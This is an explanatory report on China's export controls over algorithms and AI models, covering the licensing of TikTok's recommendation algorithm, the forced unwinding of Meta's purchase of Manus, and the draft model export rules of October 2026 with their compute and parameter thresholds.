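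## China's export controls on algorithms: TikTok and Manus

In August 2020, almost six years before the June order against Anthropic, China began requiring a license to export the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses. That gave Beijing a say in who could own TikTok's American business. In 2026 Chinese officials also undid Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, and proposed export controls on large AI models.

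### The catalog and its licensing steps

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export, created in 2001, covers technology that officials want to control for reasons other than weapons proliferation, such as national security, the public interest or environmental protection, according to the law firm Steptoe. Separate lists cover technology related to proliferation. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology revise the Catalogue together. In July 2025 they dropped controls on traditional Chinese architectural techniques and added some methods of making battery materials and extracting gallium, as reported in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

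Nobody may export a prohibited technology. For a restricted one, China's regulations on technology trade set out these steps:

1. The exporter applies to the commerce authorities, who consult the science authorities and have 30 working days to decide.
2. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent. Only then may the exporter hold substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer and sign a contract.
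3. The exporter submits the contract, and the authorities have another 15 working days to decide on the license.

Exporting a technology includes selling it outright, licensing a patent, sharing a trade secret or providing technical services. Approval must come before serious negotiations, so officials can stop a sale before the parties agree on a price.

### How the catalog reached TikTok

In the summer of 2020, President Trump was trying to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Microsoft and Oracle were among the possible buyers. On August 28 the two Chinese ministries published the catalog's first update since 2008. They added 23 categories of technology to the restricted list, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The change that mattered to TikTok expanded an existing entry on information processing to cover AI interactive interfaces and the use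 of data analysis to recommend content to individual users.

The Commerce Ministry gave general reasons for the changes, such as regulating exports and protecting economic security, and did not present them as a response to Trump, according to the law firm White & Case. But according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the state news agency Xinhua published comments on the changes the next day by Cui Fan, a trade law professor. Cui said ByteDance should go through the licensing procedures if it planned to export such technology. ByteDance's general counsel told Digital Trends that the company would follow both American and Chinese law.

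ByteDance applied for a license that September. No decision became public, American courts blocked Trump's ban, and the sale never happened.

Beijing had authority over TikTok's algorithm, which ByteDance had developed in China, but not over TikTok's American offices or users. Few buyers would have paid full price for TikTok without the algorithm.

### A license for the algorithm

Congress renewed the pressure in 2024 with a law that banned TikTok unless ByteDance sold its American business by January 19, 2025. The law also barred the new owner from cooperating with ByteDance on operating a recommendation algorithm. A buyer therefore needed the algorithm free of any tie to ByteDance, which could not transfer it without Beijing's permission.

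After returning to office, Trump postponed enforcement and looked for buyers. A deal was close in early April 2025 when he announced steep new tariffs on China. ByteDance then told the White House that Beijing would not approve the deal until the two governments had discussed trade. Trump said Beijing would have approved it in 15 minutes if he had cut tariffs slightly.

The governments agreed on a framework in Madrid that September. Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of China's internet regulator, said the framework included licensing the algorithm and that Beijing would review the technology export under its own law. The sale closed on January 22, 2026. Oracle, the American firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi each took 15 percent of a new joint venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. The venture is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

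Trump thanked President Xi Jinping for approving the deal, and a White House official said both governments had signed off. Neither government appears to have published an export license or the terms of the algorithm license, so it is unclear whether ByteDance will supply later improvements. Licensing the algorithm fits Chinese law better than American law because it lets ByteDance keep ownership, whereas Congress had wanted a complete separation. Trump addressed this by formally determining that the deal met the 2024 law's requirements.

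The control was an effective bargaining tool partly because Beijing never had to refuse a license in public. It could delay its decision for years, until relations improved. It is hard to say what Beijing got in return, because the same talks covered tariffs and other trade disputes.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Rong's *Nowhere to Run: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (2026) reports that the company became well known in the spring of 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* reports that supporters saw the move as a sensible way to run a global business, while critics linked it to geopolitical risk and investor pressure.

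On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The price was about $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Meta promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Those promises addressed American worries about Chinese influence, but they probably made the deal look worse to Beijing because China would lose the company entirely.

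### The review and the order to unwind the deal

On January 8, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would assess Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus (Caixin, *China to Review Meta's Acquisition of AI Startup Manus*, 2026). Officials mentioned several possible legal grounds, but the final decision was based on a different one.

| Ground | What officials did with it |
|---|---|
| Technology | The ministry reviewed compliance with export control and technology trade law; it published no finding |
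| Data | The ministry said companies must follow Chinese law on data transfers; no known finding |
| Investment abroad by Chinese companies | Part of the ministry's review; no known finding |
| Foreign investment in China | The basis of the April decision |
| People | Not a stated ground, but the founders reportedly could not leave China |

China's Ministry of Commerce was assessing whether Manus had needed an export license to relocate its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell to Meta, according to a Financial Times report cited in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. Cui Fan, the professor who had commented on TikTok in 2020, had called on his blog for such an investigation.

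In March, Meta said the deal met all legal requirements. That month, officials called Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report based on anonymous sources and cited by Quartz (2026).

On April 27, the foreign investment security review office of China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls this probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under review rules that took effect in 2021. Chambers, a legal publisher, points out that the buyer was American and the public seller was a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd. But the decision prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project", a term broad enough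 to include work done in China before the move to Singapore.

Chinese officials may have found investment law easier to use than export controls. The export catalog restricted AI interactive interfaces, which might have covered part of Manus's product, but it did not list agents. An export case would have required officials to show that a listed technology had left the country, while the investment rules allowed them to cancel the whole purchase.

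According to Rong, Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again. The reversal could restore the company's previous ownership, but it could not undo everything Meta had learned. Caixin reported that Meta had completed the purchase in December, and Quartz reported that work at its Singapore office was continuing in April.

### Reports about limits on foreign access

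Chinese officials also considered controls on the models themselves. Until October 2026, the evidence for this came from press reports with anonymous sources.

In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad. On July 7, Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's best models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggested that Beijing wanted the kind of influence over releases that Washington was gaining with models like Mythos. Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the discussions covered both open and closed models, including unreleased ones.

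A later Financial Times report, described in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, said officials might stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced models but would let them keep using those models online. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says there was no published rule at that stage, only reported meetings and an unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars.

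### The draft controls of October 2026

On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) took the first official action on models by proposing, in *Announcement No. 48*, to add 40 technologies to the catalog, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until November 15. The ministry does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that met any one of these conditions, as Rong sets them out:

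- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the world's top ten.

The draft would also restrict exports of models of any size trained on "important data" and prohibit exports of those trained on "core data", China's legal category for the data most sensitive for national security. It sets performance thresholds for agents too, such as restricting technology that lets at least 60 agents work together at set levels of speed and consistency. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology that helps people find software vulnerabilities.

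The computing threshold matches the one in BIS's 2025 rule on weights, but the parameter threshold can cover models that the BIS rule would not have covered. For example, a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters that uses only 100 billion of them per token could be trained on 20 trillion tokens with about an eighth of the threshold computation, but it would still qualify because of its size.

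Chan (2026) notes in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft does not name any models. Rong lists Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as having more than 2 trillion parameters. ERNIE is the most exposed to the controls because its weights are private and the draft exempts technology that is already public.

### What foreigners could still use

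The Commerce Ministry explained the limits of the draft in CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalog* (2026). Suppose a bank in Toronto wants to use a restricted model with private weights:

| How the bank gets the model | Treatment once the draft takes effect |
|---|---|
| Through an app or programming interface | Not a technology export |
| From a copy in the developer's own cloud abroad | A technology export, but may qualify for an automatic license |
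| From a copy on the bank's own servers | A technology export that needs a license |

A developer that published the weights would also get an automatic license, which the ministry says would let the company export almost as soon as it files the paperwork. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies in AI, Biomedicine and Solar Power* (2026) likewise reported that models already published would be exempt and future ones would get automatic licenses. These rules are much milder than the download limits the Financial Times described in July. Officials would still learn of each major release in advance, and they could later make the license less automatic.

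Starting immediately, and until the new catalog is final, a company must register before it exports any technology on the draft list. This applies if it transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The last condition closely matches the sale of Manus, and Rong argues that the Manus case helped shape the new policy.

On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote in *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translates the post as saying that they had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like official permission. The Chinese wording is closer to saying that they had registered and then gone ahead with open-sourcing and overseas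 licensing. Neither company had confirmed the post's claim.

By early December 2026, China had officially proposed controls on leading models and required registration, but there was no public case of officials blocking the release of open weights or cutting off foreign users. Private pressure on a developer to delay a release would be hard to detect from outside.

### How Chinese and American practice differ

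China's draft controls the transfer of technology but not ordinary use of a hosted model. BIS took a similar position in its 2025 rule on weights, and Commerce took the opposite position in June 2026. China could be stricter on open weights because it would require a license to publish them, while the EAR exclude published weights. China's registration rule also applies when a company changes hands, even if nobody sends a file abroad.

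The Chinese standard for models is also more public than the current American one. Developers can compare a new model with numbers in the draft, whereas Lutnick's letter contained no technical threshold, and the White House has not published its August framework for reviewing models. Yuyuan Tantian overstates the contrast when it presents it as a difference of principle between China's measurable criteria and American rules that favor some countries over others. The Chinese ministry promises easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed. The top-ten test will also shift whenever a competitor releases a better model. The ministry can require registration in other cases by sending a notice, which resembles an is-informed letter, although registering is a lighter duty than getting a license.

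A Chinese developer has a clearer path to approval in routine cases. It decides whether its technology is on the list, registers, and, once the catalog is final, applies for a license under a process with fixed deadlines. Lawyers involved in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had adopted many of the companies' suggestions since the first draft, though companies still wanted clearer instructions.

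That path was of little use to ByteDance or Manus. ByteDance applied for a license in 2020 and got its answer through trade talks between two presidents more than five years later. Manus had already moved and been sold when the review began, and the order set no conditions under which the sale could stand. Anthropic also faced an order written for one company, but it negotiated an end to it within 18 days.
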